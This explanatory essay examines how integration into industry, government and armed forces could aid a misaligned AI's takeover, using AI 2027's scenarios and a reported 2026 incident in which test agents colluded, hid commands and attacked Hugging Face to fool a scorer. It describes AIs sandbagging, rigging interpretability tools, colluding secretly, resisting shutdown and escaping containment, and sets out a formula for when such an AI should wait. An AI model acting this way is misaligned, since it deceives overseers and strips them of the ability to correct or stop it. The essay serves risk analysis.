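# What economic, industrial and military integration gives a misaligned AI in takeover scenarios

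## What the takeover stories use integration for

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more artificial intelligence systems gain power over humanity that humans cannot reverse. In most published accounts the system is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. This can happen without anyone tampering with the system. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026), writing about military AI, notes that misalignment can emerge during training. Researchers and forecasters have written several detailed takeover stories. In many of them, people find the AI useful and put it to work in companies, factories, ministries and armed forces, and the AI later uses those positions to take power.

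Writers of takeover stories have to explain how an AI model, which is a large file of numbers run on computers in a data centre, could act on the physical world. *Memetic Judo #2*, a forum post about answering common doubts on AI risk, addresses the doubt that an AI without robot bodies has very limited ways to affect the real world and would probably not turn on people while it relied on them for servers and power. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research group on robot safety, similarly write that digital AI acts on the physical world "only through human hands".

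It is roughly true that software has no hands, but this is less reassuring than it sounds, because people do much of what software tells them to do. Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker who has written widely on AI risk, answered the objection in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), where he wrote that AIs could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money through research and trading. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who set out to bring down civilisation using only the internet, and thinks we should worry about either group. Karnofsky also expects people to spread AIs throughout the economy because it is profitable, perhaps giving them control of robots and weapons, though he adds that this "isn't strictly necessary" for the situation to be dangerous. People who argue about factories, armies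 and supply chains in takeover scenarios mainly disagree about how far that is true.

Integration here means giving an AI a working role in companies, factories, infrastructure, government or armed forces, with authority to act. That authority matters because, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, letting an AI execute actions rather than only recommend them removes a chance for someone to review the decision first. They write an AI's effective power as a function of its cognitive abilities, autonomy, resources, delegated authority, coordination with other systems, and the institutions and controls around it. They put no numbers into the function, so it can't be used to estimate an AI's power, but it does show that cognitive abilities are only one factor and that integration changes most of the others.

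Some military integration already exists. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), the American military struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran and used AI tools to synthesise intelligence, help rank targets and build strike packages. These uses are mostly advisory, but the article predicts that armed forces will adopt agents, AI systems that take actions themselves, over the next few years.

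### Five things integration can supply

In takeover stories, integration most obviously gives a misaligned AI the ability to act in the world. For example, if an office manager gives an AI access to the building's control system and a company credit card, it can unlock doors, turn off the heating and call out a plumber, whereas before it could only describe doing these things.

Hard power is the ability to compel people by physical force, as armies and police do, so it works even on people who refuse. Software that directs the guards at a shopping centre has a little of it, because the guards will remove a visitor it marks, whether or not the visitor is willing to leave. In the bad ending of AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, all seems well until the AIs have enough hard power. An AI might also get what it wants without force. The philosopher Adam Bales, in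 *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), observes that nations often find it easier to benefit from each other's labour through trade than through war, and that an AI which attacked people would invite retaliation, including from whatever other AIs people still controlled.

Takeover stories also use integration to explain how an AI could keep itself running without humans. Disks fail in every data centre, and technicians replace them. An AI that draws up a technician's schedule has useful help, but it still needs the technician. If it also had machines that could replace the disks, make new ones and keep the power stations running, it would be self-sufficient in the sense used in the literature, meaning it could maintain and expand itself without human labour.

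Integration can also provide cover, a legitimate reason for activity that would otherwise look suspicious. This is useful only while somebody could still intervene. A removals firm, for example, can hire forty lorries for one night without attracting the questions a private person would. In AI 2027 the cover is political, and the AI uses the race with China as an excuse for ever wider deployment. Karnofsky describes AIs inside a single company that appear to be working on profitable projects while actually using the company's servers as a headquarters.

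Users depend on an AI when withdrawing it would do them more harm than they are willing to accept. Suppose a hospital has let software draw up its staff rotas for ten years and no longer employs anyone who can do the job by hand. Its managers will not switch the software off on suspicion alone. They have the authority to do so, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep the right to shut a system down and still lack an acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards.

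One deployment can supply several of these at once. A robot factory managed by an AI gives it a means of acting, some of its upkeep, and an excuse for buying many motors. None of this amounts to takeover by itself, and Bales explains why using a distinction from political philosophy between power to do things and power over people. Power to do things can grow without anyone else losing any, as when a researcher who cures a disease gains money and influence while the patients gain health. But someone always loses when an agent gains illegitimate power over people. The usual argument that AIs will seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal, concerns power to do things. Concluding that humans would be disempowered requires a further argument, for instance that the AI would take resources people need, or would control people to stop them from interfering.

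### Three outcomes

People use "takeover" loosely for at least three outcomes, and they make very different demands on an AI.

Loss of control is the point after which humans can no longer correct, replace or shut off the AI, whether or not they know it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which covers AI systems operating outside anyone's control where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Under either definition, daily life could go on unchanged for some time. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) distinguish losing control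 of an AI from losing control of the things people care about, such as a reliable supply of food. They object, with some justification, that writers often imply that the first leads to the second when it is not always clear how.

Sienicki and Sienicki define lasting disempowerment as humanity permanently losing meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, and any realistic means of regaining it. People could still be numerous and prosperous throughout. Bales divides disempowerment into domination, where AIs hold illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, where people can no longer build decent lives for themselves; and disenfranchisement, where humanity has no say in how civilisation develops. These don't always occur together. In one of his cases, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and live well on them, while AIs control the rest of the galaxy and decide what becomes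 of it.

The most demanding outcome is one in which every human dies and the AI survives. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the policy research organisation RAND, led a small team that studied whether an AI could cause human extinction, and described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He writes that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI would also have to survive without humans. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out a sceptical argument that powerful AI will arrive before AI that can sustain itself, so if civilisation collapsed, the AI would die out and some humans would survive.

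### What "needed" means

What an AI would need depends on the outcome being considered. For human extinction, Vermeer's team concluded in the RAND study that an AI would need four things: the objective of wiping out humanity, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade humans to help and to hide its actions for long enough, and the ability to carry on without human support.

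In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory replied that those who seize power seldom do it by killing everybody. In 1940, for example, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. The Observatory argues that taking control would be far easier for an AI than killing everyone, and that an AI in control could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

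The example is weaker than it looks. A German army was already fighting on Dutch soil, so the bombing was only part of the force involved, and the occupation ended after five years because armies from outside intervened. The example is decent evidence that taking control can require little killing, but not that control lasts. Most of the disagreement disappears once the two outcomes are separated. Vermeer was listing requirements for extinction and the Observatory was talking mainly about loss of control, so both could be right.

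There is a second ambiguity in "needed". A capability is necessary for an outcome if the outcome cannot happen without it, and sufficient if an AI that has it will succeed whatever else it lacks. Many capabilities are neither, and only make success more likely, faster or safer for the AI. These still matter a good deal, since an AI that might fail has a reason to wait until it has them.

Suppose an AI commands a hundred thousand armed robots. The robots are unnecessary for loss of control, because an AI with copies running on servers that nobody could find would already have escaped correction. They are not sufficient either, because humans have not lost control if officers can find out in time that they should cut the robots' power and shut down the AI, and can still do so. The army would plainly help make disempowerment last, as it could guard the data centres against anyone who came to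 turn them off. But paid or deceived humans might guard them too, and people might depend on the AI too much to try to turn it off.

Machines that can do physical work become necessary if the AI is to survive human extinction, because no humans would be left to mend the power lines. Weapons don't help with repairs, and robot soldiers would eventually break down without robot mechanics. The two roles do overlap, since a soldier and a mechanic would both use high mobility and dexterous manipulation. Analysts at RAND, who think the benefits of advanced robots likely outweigh the risks, single out these features as ones that could create serious vulnerabilities in combination with general AI. Vermeer requires that an AI keep going long enough to kill the remaining survivors, and a warehouse of spare parts might be enough for that, but surviving indefinitely takes an industry that makes the parts.

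Whether a capability is necessary also depends on how broadly it is described. Almost any takeover requires some way of affecting the physical world, but this doesn't imply that robots are necessary, since an AI could hire people instead.

### What a scenario is evidence of

Much of the material on these questions consists of stories, which are an odd kind of evidence. A story can show that a series of steps fits together, with each step leaving the AI in a position to take the next. That gives some reason to doubt a flat claim that takeover is impossible because, for example, the AI "has no body". A story also forces the writer to say who builds the robots and who signs the contract, and vague arguments tend to fail on such details.

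A story cannot show that its steps are likely. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole sequence has about an 11 percent chance (0.8^10). Extra detail makes a story more vivid and, if anything, less probable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares include a takeover story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *One Extinction Scenario*, they say that their story is not a prediction, and that a few plausible choices are enough to make any particular path very unlikely.

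They also argue that the outcome may be more predictable than the path, because many paths lead to it. This is logically sound, since twenty mutually exclusive paths with a 4 percent chance each would add up to 80 percent. But one well-told story doesn't show that the other nineteen paths exist or that each has a 4 percent chance. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for separate evidence at every step, and warn that support for one step does not automatically carry over to the whole pathway. That evidence is thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, lists a lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in what is known about loss of control. According to the report, systems at that time posed no immediate risk of this kind, and the evidence was inconclusive on whether their capabilities and tendencies would grow into one.

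Stories are more useful for testing claims about necessity, though they can only disprove them. A single workable story in which an AI takes power without an army shows that an army is not necessary. Any number of stories with armies would not show that one is necessary, since the writers may simply have found armies easier to imagine. The Existential Risk Observatory makes a similar complaint about the RAND study, which examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change and gave no reason why an advanced AI should keep to those three. Whether a story without an army is workable depends on engineering and human behaviour, not on how well it is written.

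## The AI 2027 race ending step by step

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells one of the most detailed takeover stories. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from 2025 onwards, and splits into two endings in October 2027. In the race ending, the United States keeps using an AI that OpenBrain's researchers suspect is misaligned, and humanity dies in 2030.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI. He wrote the scenario with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the competitive forecaster Eli Lifland. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, and the team published the scenario on 3 April 2025. They wrote it one period at a time, asking what would happen next until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They also ran tabletop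 exercises. Kokotajlo told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that about ten people would play the American president, the Chinese Communist Party, the companies, the public and the AIs, and that whoever played the AIs could decide whether they were misaligned. The team says the scenario drew on about 25 exercises and comments from more than 100 people. That probably caught many implausible moves by governments and companies, but no participant could know how a superhuman AI would act.

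The year in the title of AI 2027 was never a firm prediction. When the scenario was published, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028. It later slipped to 2030, while Lifland's was about 2035, according to Lifland's podcast interview in AXRP's *50* (2026). In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo then moved his median for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would sooner keep than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The next update shortened the timelines slightly more. In it, the AI Futures Project estimated that reality was moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed, and calculated that a steady 75 percent would bring the automated coder in mid-2027. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The team also noted that China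 had apparently not merged its AI companies into one national project, as the scenario had predicted it would. The comparison mostly tracks technical progress, so it provides little evidence about how committees and generals would behave later in the scenario.

### October 2027 to mid-2030

By September 2027, OpenBrain relies on Agent-4, an AI that does AI research better than any human. Agent-4 has developed its own goals, which are roughly to keep doing research and to gain knowledge and resources. Its overseers find that it does better on some safety tasks when they add random noise to its network, as if it had been using some of its ability to do those tasks badly. Tools that examine its internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover at odd moments. This evidence isn't proof, and Agent-4 already handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity and much of its daily work. Someone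 leaks a memo about the evidence to the press, and the government and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee. DeepCent, a Chinese competitor, is only two months behind, and the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins the committee's trust partly with a rigged tool for reading AI thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. By December it is advising cabinet members, members of Congress and military leaders. Most of them talk to it for hours a day, and those who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who do.

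In 2028 Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and promises that within months they will have weapons that can resist China's. The commanders put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. The Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing, as it and Agent-5 have secretly agreed to support each other against humans. To speed up the military build-up, both countries create special economic zones, where the government waives ordinary rules, and make an AI the central planner. Most of the new manufacturing capacity goes into building more capacity.

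Both countries are heavily armed by 2029, when the AIs propose a peace deal under which each country will replace its AI with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. People believe Consensus-1 will want both nations to flourish, but it actually serves a compromise between the two misaligned AIs. Robots and factories spread across the world and, in mid-2030, Consensus-1 decides that the remaining humans are too much of an impediment. It kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

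The table sets out the handovers in the order in which Kokotajlo and colleagues describe them.

| When | What people hand over | Who agrees, and why | What the AI gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Continued use of Agent-4 inside OpenBrain | The Oversight Committee, 6–4, because the evidence is circumstantial and China is close behind | Time and computing power to design its own successor |
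| November 2027 | More autonomy for Agent-5 in business, lobbying and military research | The committee, which sees impressive prototypes and a chance to beat China | Authority to act outside AI research |
| December 2027 | A place as adviser to senior officials | The officials, because it makes them better at their jobs | Inside knowledge, influence, and users who would hate to lose it |
| First half of 2028 | Nearly full control of OpenBrain's computers, and release to the public | OpenBrain and the authorities, who almost always accept its recommendations | Popularity, a role throughout the economy, and monitors that no longer work |
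| 2028 | A role in the armed forces and arms industry | Military leaders on both sides, who fear the other side's weapons | Weapons, with fewer humans in the loop |
| 2028 | Economic zones with AI as central planner | Governments for military strength, investors for profit, workers for high pay | Factories, and a million new robots a month by the end of the year |
| 2029 | Replacement of both countries' AIs by Consensus-1 | Both governments, to end the arms race | Freedom from any rival AI |
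| Late 2029 to early 2030 | More zones, then land where people live | Investors who expect fortunes and governments that the AI has captured | An industry that can run without people |
| Mid-2030 | Nothing | Nobody | The remaining land, and no human opposition |

### Control goes before the factories

In December 2027, Agent-5 has no robot factories or economic zones, and the military has not yet taken humans out of the loop. AI 2027 says that Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup that month, but that humans could still likely "pull the plug" if they tried. It adds that this was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. On AXRP, Lifland also put the point of no return in late 2027. The zones appear around the middle of 2028 or later, so the robot industry cannot be the cause of humans losing control in this story.

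In January 2028, Agent-5's data centres would still be on American soil, and soldiers could presumably cut the power. This is consistent with humans having lost their last chance in December if, from then on, nobody with the authority to shut Agent-5 down will decide to do it. AI 2027 doesn't explain how Agent-5 would survive a power cut. It assumes that nobody orders one, because officials depend on Agent-5, fear China and see only evidence that Agent-5 has arranged for them.

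This is probably the most doubtful step in the story, and it comes before any robots. A commentator in an 80,000 Hours video about the scenario objects that the public would not accept either ending, so neither could happen without a collapse of democratic influence. AI 2027 does include some resistance. In November 2027 most Americans favour negotiating with China, but the president carries on racing. Whether a president could keep doing this for months, with a leaked warning in the newspapers, is a political question that more detail about factories would not answer.

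AI 2027 keeps Agent-4 inside OpenBrain, whereas in many older stories a misaligned AI escapes from its developer. Lifland thinks an escaped AI would have too little computing power to keep up with the AIs still inside the companies, and might get caught. If it stays, it can take over the company and then the government, and so direct "the most powerful people in the world". On this reasoning, access to company and government leaders is more useful to the AI at this stage than access to factories.

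The weapons and factories still matter in the story. AI 2027 notes that in late 2027 humans lead in physical capabilities and have nuclear weapons, so they might be able to stop Agent-5 permanently or set it back for a long time if it acted rashly. The weapons remove that danger, and by late 2029 everyone knows that humans would lose a fight. AI 2027 adds that most people wouldn't resist anyway, because the AIs have captured their political institutions. The factories let the AIs do without people, and Lifland says that the AIs spend the time after 2027 making very sure they have a self-sufficient base. On the story's assumptions, humans could not have corrected Agent-5 even if governments had refused to create the zones. But without the factories, Agent-5 would still have depended on people to keep its computers running, so it could not have killed everyone without losing that support.

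In the full AI 2027 story, hard power determines when the AI can safely turn on people, who have already lost the ability to stop it by then. The online summary could be misread on this point because it ties humanity's disempowerment to the AIs having enough hard power. When 80,000 Hours asked Kokotajlo how likely it was that AIs would have to build robots to take over, he answered without saying that they would. He expects superintelligence to arrive first, while most people are still doing their jobs much as they do today. He expects robots next because they help with almost anything, including making money, mending roads and beating China.

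The scenario's notes on weapons suggest that even the military step depends less on factories than it first appears. They list five things Agent-5 might offer. Two are machines: small autonomous attack drones, and undersea drones that follow enemy nuclear submarines (AI 2027 says a few thousand of these might be enough). The other three are uses of Agent-5 itself, for military intelligence, command and control, and espionage, which a general could accept without anyone building a new factory.

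AI 2027 says in a note on the zones that the young robot economy depends on shipments from the human economy and grows faster because of them. The AI therefore isn't self-sufficient when the first zones open, and only becomes so as they mature. AI 2027 doesn't give a date for this, and Lifland told AXRP that the authors hadn't thought much about the exact timing of the final attack.

Having the factories also doesn't give an AI a reason to kill anyone. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50 percent, and says that many of his co-authors were close to 50 percent when they wrote the scenario. Keeping people alive would slow the AI's building programme only a little, and the AI might care about them very slightly. An AI that no longer needs human workers has lost one reason to spare them, but it might have others.

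### The same industry under a different AI

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate, and outside researchers join the safety team. They question isolated copies, whose contradictory answers give OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. The company goes back to an older model and builds a line of AIs that reason in readable English. By April 2028 it has Safer-4, which is vastly smarter than any human and does what its overseers want.

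The zones, robots and weapons still arrive. The United States and China announce the zones in February 2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues reason that America builds about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain, worth $10 trillion, could buy those factories with a fraction of a percent of its shares. AI 2027 projects a million machines a month by mid-2028, about six months earlier than in the race ending. AIs watch factory workers through cameras and tell them how to install each part. The Pentagon gets first claim on the robots, and the arms race pushes both countries to trust their AIs with more.

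The slowdown ending also has a Consensus-1, running on chips that can run nothing else. The main difference is that when China's misaligned AI, DeepCent-2, secretly offers Safer-4 a deal, Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House. The new industry then goes towards cheap goods, a basic income and spaceflight, and nobody uses it to replace humanity. Humans keep control of the AI, though it is not reassuring that control rests with a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials.

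The Chinese leadership does much worse. DeepCent-2 has betrayed it in return for a share of space. When pro-democracy protests spread around 2030, the government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them, and a bloodless, drone-assisted coup removes the government. For the Party, this is a takeover by an AI it had put into its own army and administration, though readers may welcome the result. An AI that runs a country's industry and army will use them for whatever goals it has, and the Party had misjudged those goals.

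The two endings are useful to compare because the industry is so similar in both, but the writers chose the happy result in advance. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that they started from an acceptable outcome and looked for the smallest change to the story that might plausibly lead there. Lifland says they tried for a while to write a version that relied less on a short pause being enough, but couldn't make it realistic. If Safer-4 were misaligned, the people in the story would have no way of knowing until it was too late, and by May 2028 the zones are running.

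### Weapons without the factories

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a third course of events. Steven Veld wrote it during a research training programme, and Lifland and Kokotajlo helped choose the events. His two main changes are that three American companies are within a month of each other and that Agent-4 resists when humans move to shut it down. He also makes alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent. The close race fits present conditions better than the original scenario did, and Lifland told AXRP that he now considers a close race more likely.

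Before the shutdown, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and that copy allies itself with DeepCent's AI, later named Deep-2. In November 2027 Agent-4 spreads its weights, the numbers that make up the model, across the internet and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen begin using it, cautiously at first. As the threat of war grows, many of them put it in charge of targeting for drone swarms and cruise missiles, and it hacks into the military software of others. Deep-2 gains control of a substantial part of China's military technology. Neither AI manages to compromise any country's nuclear command systems.

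Even with all this, the two AIs put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10 percent, and much of that chance depends on turning humans against each other. An Iranian drone swarm then strikes an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Washington retaliates but declines to escalate, so the AIs agree to a settlement. Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3, an aligned American AI, gets the last quarter to look after for the United States and its allies.

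Agent-5 had far better prospects in December 2027, despite having far fewer weapons, because the strongest government in the world trusted it and its only serious rival was willing to conspire with it. Agent-4, by contrast, faces an aligned AI whose country has much more computing power and has already judged Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned. In these stories, an AI can escape human control without access to weapons, and having that access isn't enough for it to take over. Access still helps a lot, because the threat of using the weapons helps the AIs win three quarters of the universe. People continue to live well on Earth, much as in Bales's case of humans who keep their planet but lose the galaxy.

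All this happens before any industrial explosion, the rapid growth that occurs when robots and factories build more of themselves. The deal is still possible without those factories, but the AIs expect to need nearly a year to produce enough chips that can run only the treaty-enforcing AI. In the meantime, governments have to switch off about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power. Agent-4 and Deep-2 can't wait and build up an industry of their own, because Elara-3 would overtake them. Veld thinks they would have taken over if they had had more time.

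He also says the deal could plausibly have collapsed into a world war and an attempted takeover, and that he chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model. Kokotajlo says events move a bit too fast and turn out a bit too well for his taste, though similar things happen quite often in the team's tabletop exercises.

The three stories come from one small group, and all assume that AI goes from automating research to superintelligence within about a year. That assumption largely determines the order of events, because factories take longer than a year to build, so control is bound to be at stake before they exist. Lifland's own median for the gap between an automated coder and superintelligence is now about two years, and he told AXRP that his 80th percentile is ten. Over ten years, companies might fill the world with AI-managed robots before any AI could capture a government,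 and the factories could then contribute to the loss of control itself.

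## How useful service becomes dependence, and why an AI would wait

In AI 2027, nobody orders the power cut that might stop Agent-5, partly because officials have come to rely on it. In an essay on whether an AI company could overpower nations, Ajeya Cotra, who studies loss-of-control risks at the AI evaluation organisation METR, argues that people will need AI to protect them from other AI, so giving it up would be dangerous as well as inconvenient. That danger explains the officials' inaction better than convenience alone, since a minister who merely liked an AI adviser would presumably drop it on hearing that it might be working against the government.

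AI can now find so many flaws in important software that developers have to use AI to find and patch them in time. Cotra compares this to police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. She thinks auditors may likewise need AI to catch AI-assisted fraud, and that cities may need drone police if drones can hunt down anyone anywhere. Eventually every country's armed forces would depend wholly on AI for protection against other countries' forces. Whoever controlled the AI would then have great leverage over the institutions using it.

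Control could lie with a company. Cotra observes that the leading companies are within a few months of each other and that their chatbots are fairly interchangeable. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, that short lead could become a huge gap in capability, and no one could defend against the leader's AI without using that same AI. Control could also lie with the AI itself. Cotra writes that if the systems running the American and Chinese armed forces were both misaligned, they might cooperate against both governments, as they do in AI 2027.

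### How well the argument holds up

AI creates new threats. In autumn 2026, AI helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind most of the world's websites. The former Pentagon official Brett Goldstein writes in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (2026) that the National Security Agency (NSA) told organisations to patch immediately or go offline, and that attackers were exploiting the flaws within days. When Goldstein ran technology for the city of Chicago, he let others try a new patch first in case it broke something, but he says companies can no longer wait.

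Hurried patching can itself cause failures. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes outages that November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said patching after the PHP alert had left some NSA systems unable to come back up. The other outages are poor evidence for Cotra's argument. Microsoft blamed its outage on a defect in a network fix from the summer and said AI agents had not caused it, and the government saw no sign that the failures were linked.

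Even the NSA outage is limited evidence of dependence on AI. The flaws that AI found meant that patching could not wait, but an organisation that had switched off all its AI tools could still have installed the patches, because it relied on its software suppliers for them, as it had for decades.

It is less clear whether only AI can counter AI. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is not quite as good at fixing bugs as at exploiting them. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points to other possible defences, including humans, ordinary software whose properties people can verify, and AI that has no long-term aims. Looking for backdoors in code, for example, doesn't seem to require a system that plans years ahead. An institution protected by AI without long-term aims would still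 depend on AI, but not on one that might be waiting to betray it.

On the other hand, OpenAI already relies on AI to monitor AI. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. The monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI also expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. I think this is better evidence for Cotra's argument than the outages are.

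Reliance on AI gives leverage to a particular AI, or its owner, only if users cannot switch to another. A hospital that can change AI suppliers in an afternoon has little to fear from any one supplier. Governments can also put pressure on AI companies. Sergey's *Questioning Power* recounts how the American government threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label previously reserved for companies such as Huawei. However, the threat doesn't show how well the government could have managed without Anthropic's models.

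Switching to another model helps less if the replacement is misaligned too. Carlsmith notes that models from different companies may all be misaligned if the companies train them in similar ways. Cotra proposes making AI companies sell any model they use internally. That would stop a company from keeping the best AI to itself, but if the model were misaligned, its buyers would get a misaligned model too. She also proposes training models to obey the law rather than the company, with a third party to verify it.

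### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its models. Each AI agent received a piece of software with a known flaw and had to exploit that flaw to retrieve hidden data. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. Cotra and two others wrote the report, which ran to 91 pages, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. The agents' main message board held over 70,000 messages and files, posted in less than a week.

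Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn more about an automated scorer so that they could fool it. Cotra had assumed that the agents wanted the answers to the test, but they had already found a general way to get those and believed that the scorer would check how they had done it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. The investigators didn't see any agent succeed in rewriting its records afterwards, but their data covered only 7 to 13 July.

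Cotra concluded that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. On the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, she said it might be "the clearest warning shot we ever get". She expects that within another six months the most advanced agents will probably be able to set up a lasting covert operation inside an AI company. It could compromise the company's monitoring and recruit newer models while staff handed over more and more of their work. By the time the operation controlled the company, governments and armed forces might depend on the company's systems. Dependence comes late in this sequence and mainly helps the AIs get from controlling a company to having hard power.

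Her "halfway" is a judgement, with no agreed scale to check it against. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach counts about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days but argues that they do not amount to a rogue AI. Dubach also separates what the models did from what the system around them permitted. The agents showed cooperation, ambition and concealment, all of which would be useful in a takeover, but there is much less evidence that they wanted power for anything beyond the test.

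### Withdrawing AI in 2026

If institutions already depended on AI in Cotra's sense, they would find it very hard to withdraw a system they distrusted. OpenAI managed several withdrawals in 2026. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped its most advanced models in research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning (training through rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a further pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that during that pause the company also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar".

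These pauses count against any claim that AI companies can no longer stop. They are a weak test of whether customers can do without AI. ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for outside developers kept running in September, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报, and nobody outside the company had yet built their work around GPT-6.1 Astra. The restrictions after the July attack are a closer test, because OpenAI's own researchers lost tools they were using. The company restored a limited version fairly quickly, and says its new security standards have brought great cost and delays.

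Competition also makes stopping harder. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, around the time of the August announcement, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards. OpenAI therefore risked falling behind, but it still paused again the next month.

In an earlier case, by contrast, objections from many users were enough to bring a model back. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025 and quickly restored it, as Time's *When your favorite chatbot dies* recounts. Some of these users had come to regard the model as a trusted companion, but they did not depend on it for their safety. None of these cases involved switching off an AI that a hospital or an army needed to keep people alive.

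### Acting now or waiting

A misaligned AI that expects people to become more dependent on it has a reason to be patient. Suppose it could try to take power now or in a year. Let p1 be its chance of success now, p2 its chance in a year if it is still in place, and d the chance that people catch or replace it in the meantime. If it cares only about succeeding, it should wait when

p2 × (1 − d) > p1.

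Nobody knows the real values of p1, p2 and d, but suppose p1 is 0.6 and p2 is 0.9. If d is 0.2, waiting gives a 0.72 chance of success, so the AI waits. If d is 0.4, waiting gives only 0.54, so it acts now. The break-even value of d is 1 − p1/p2, which is one third here.

Integration can raise p2 by giving the AI new roles in factories or ministries, and lower d by making the AI hard for users to replace. This lets Consensus-1 wait until 2030 in AI 2027. Growing rivals would lower p2, which is why the AI in some other stories attacks early. *Will there be an AI hegemon* argues that would-be conquerors such as Napoleon typically failed once their expansion slowed, because threatened states had time to form coalitions. Waiting carries this risk for an AI too, but probably less of it if nobody suspects the AI, whereas Napoleon's neighbours could see his armies.

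The Hugging Face incident provides some evidence that noticing warning signs doesn't always lead people to stop an AI. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. Another team had noticed agents using a message board a month before that. OpenAI did better in September, when an agent got around network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. An alert went off within 15 minutes, reviewers received it three minutes later, and the company abandoned that training run.

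Companies also replace models routinely, even when they don't suspect them of anything. This alone could bring d close to 1 over a full year for a present-day model. Waiting would then make sense only if the AI expected its successors to share its goals, or could shape them, as Agent-4 does when it designs Agent-5.

Carlsmith's framework adds conditions that the inequality leaves out. An AI must first be able to make plans, stick to them and consider seizing power as an option. It must also care about outcomes far enough ahead for the power to be useful. For example, an AI that only wants to finish a coding task in the next ten minutes has no use for a plan that takes a year.

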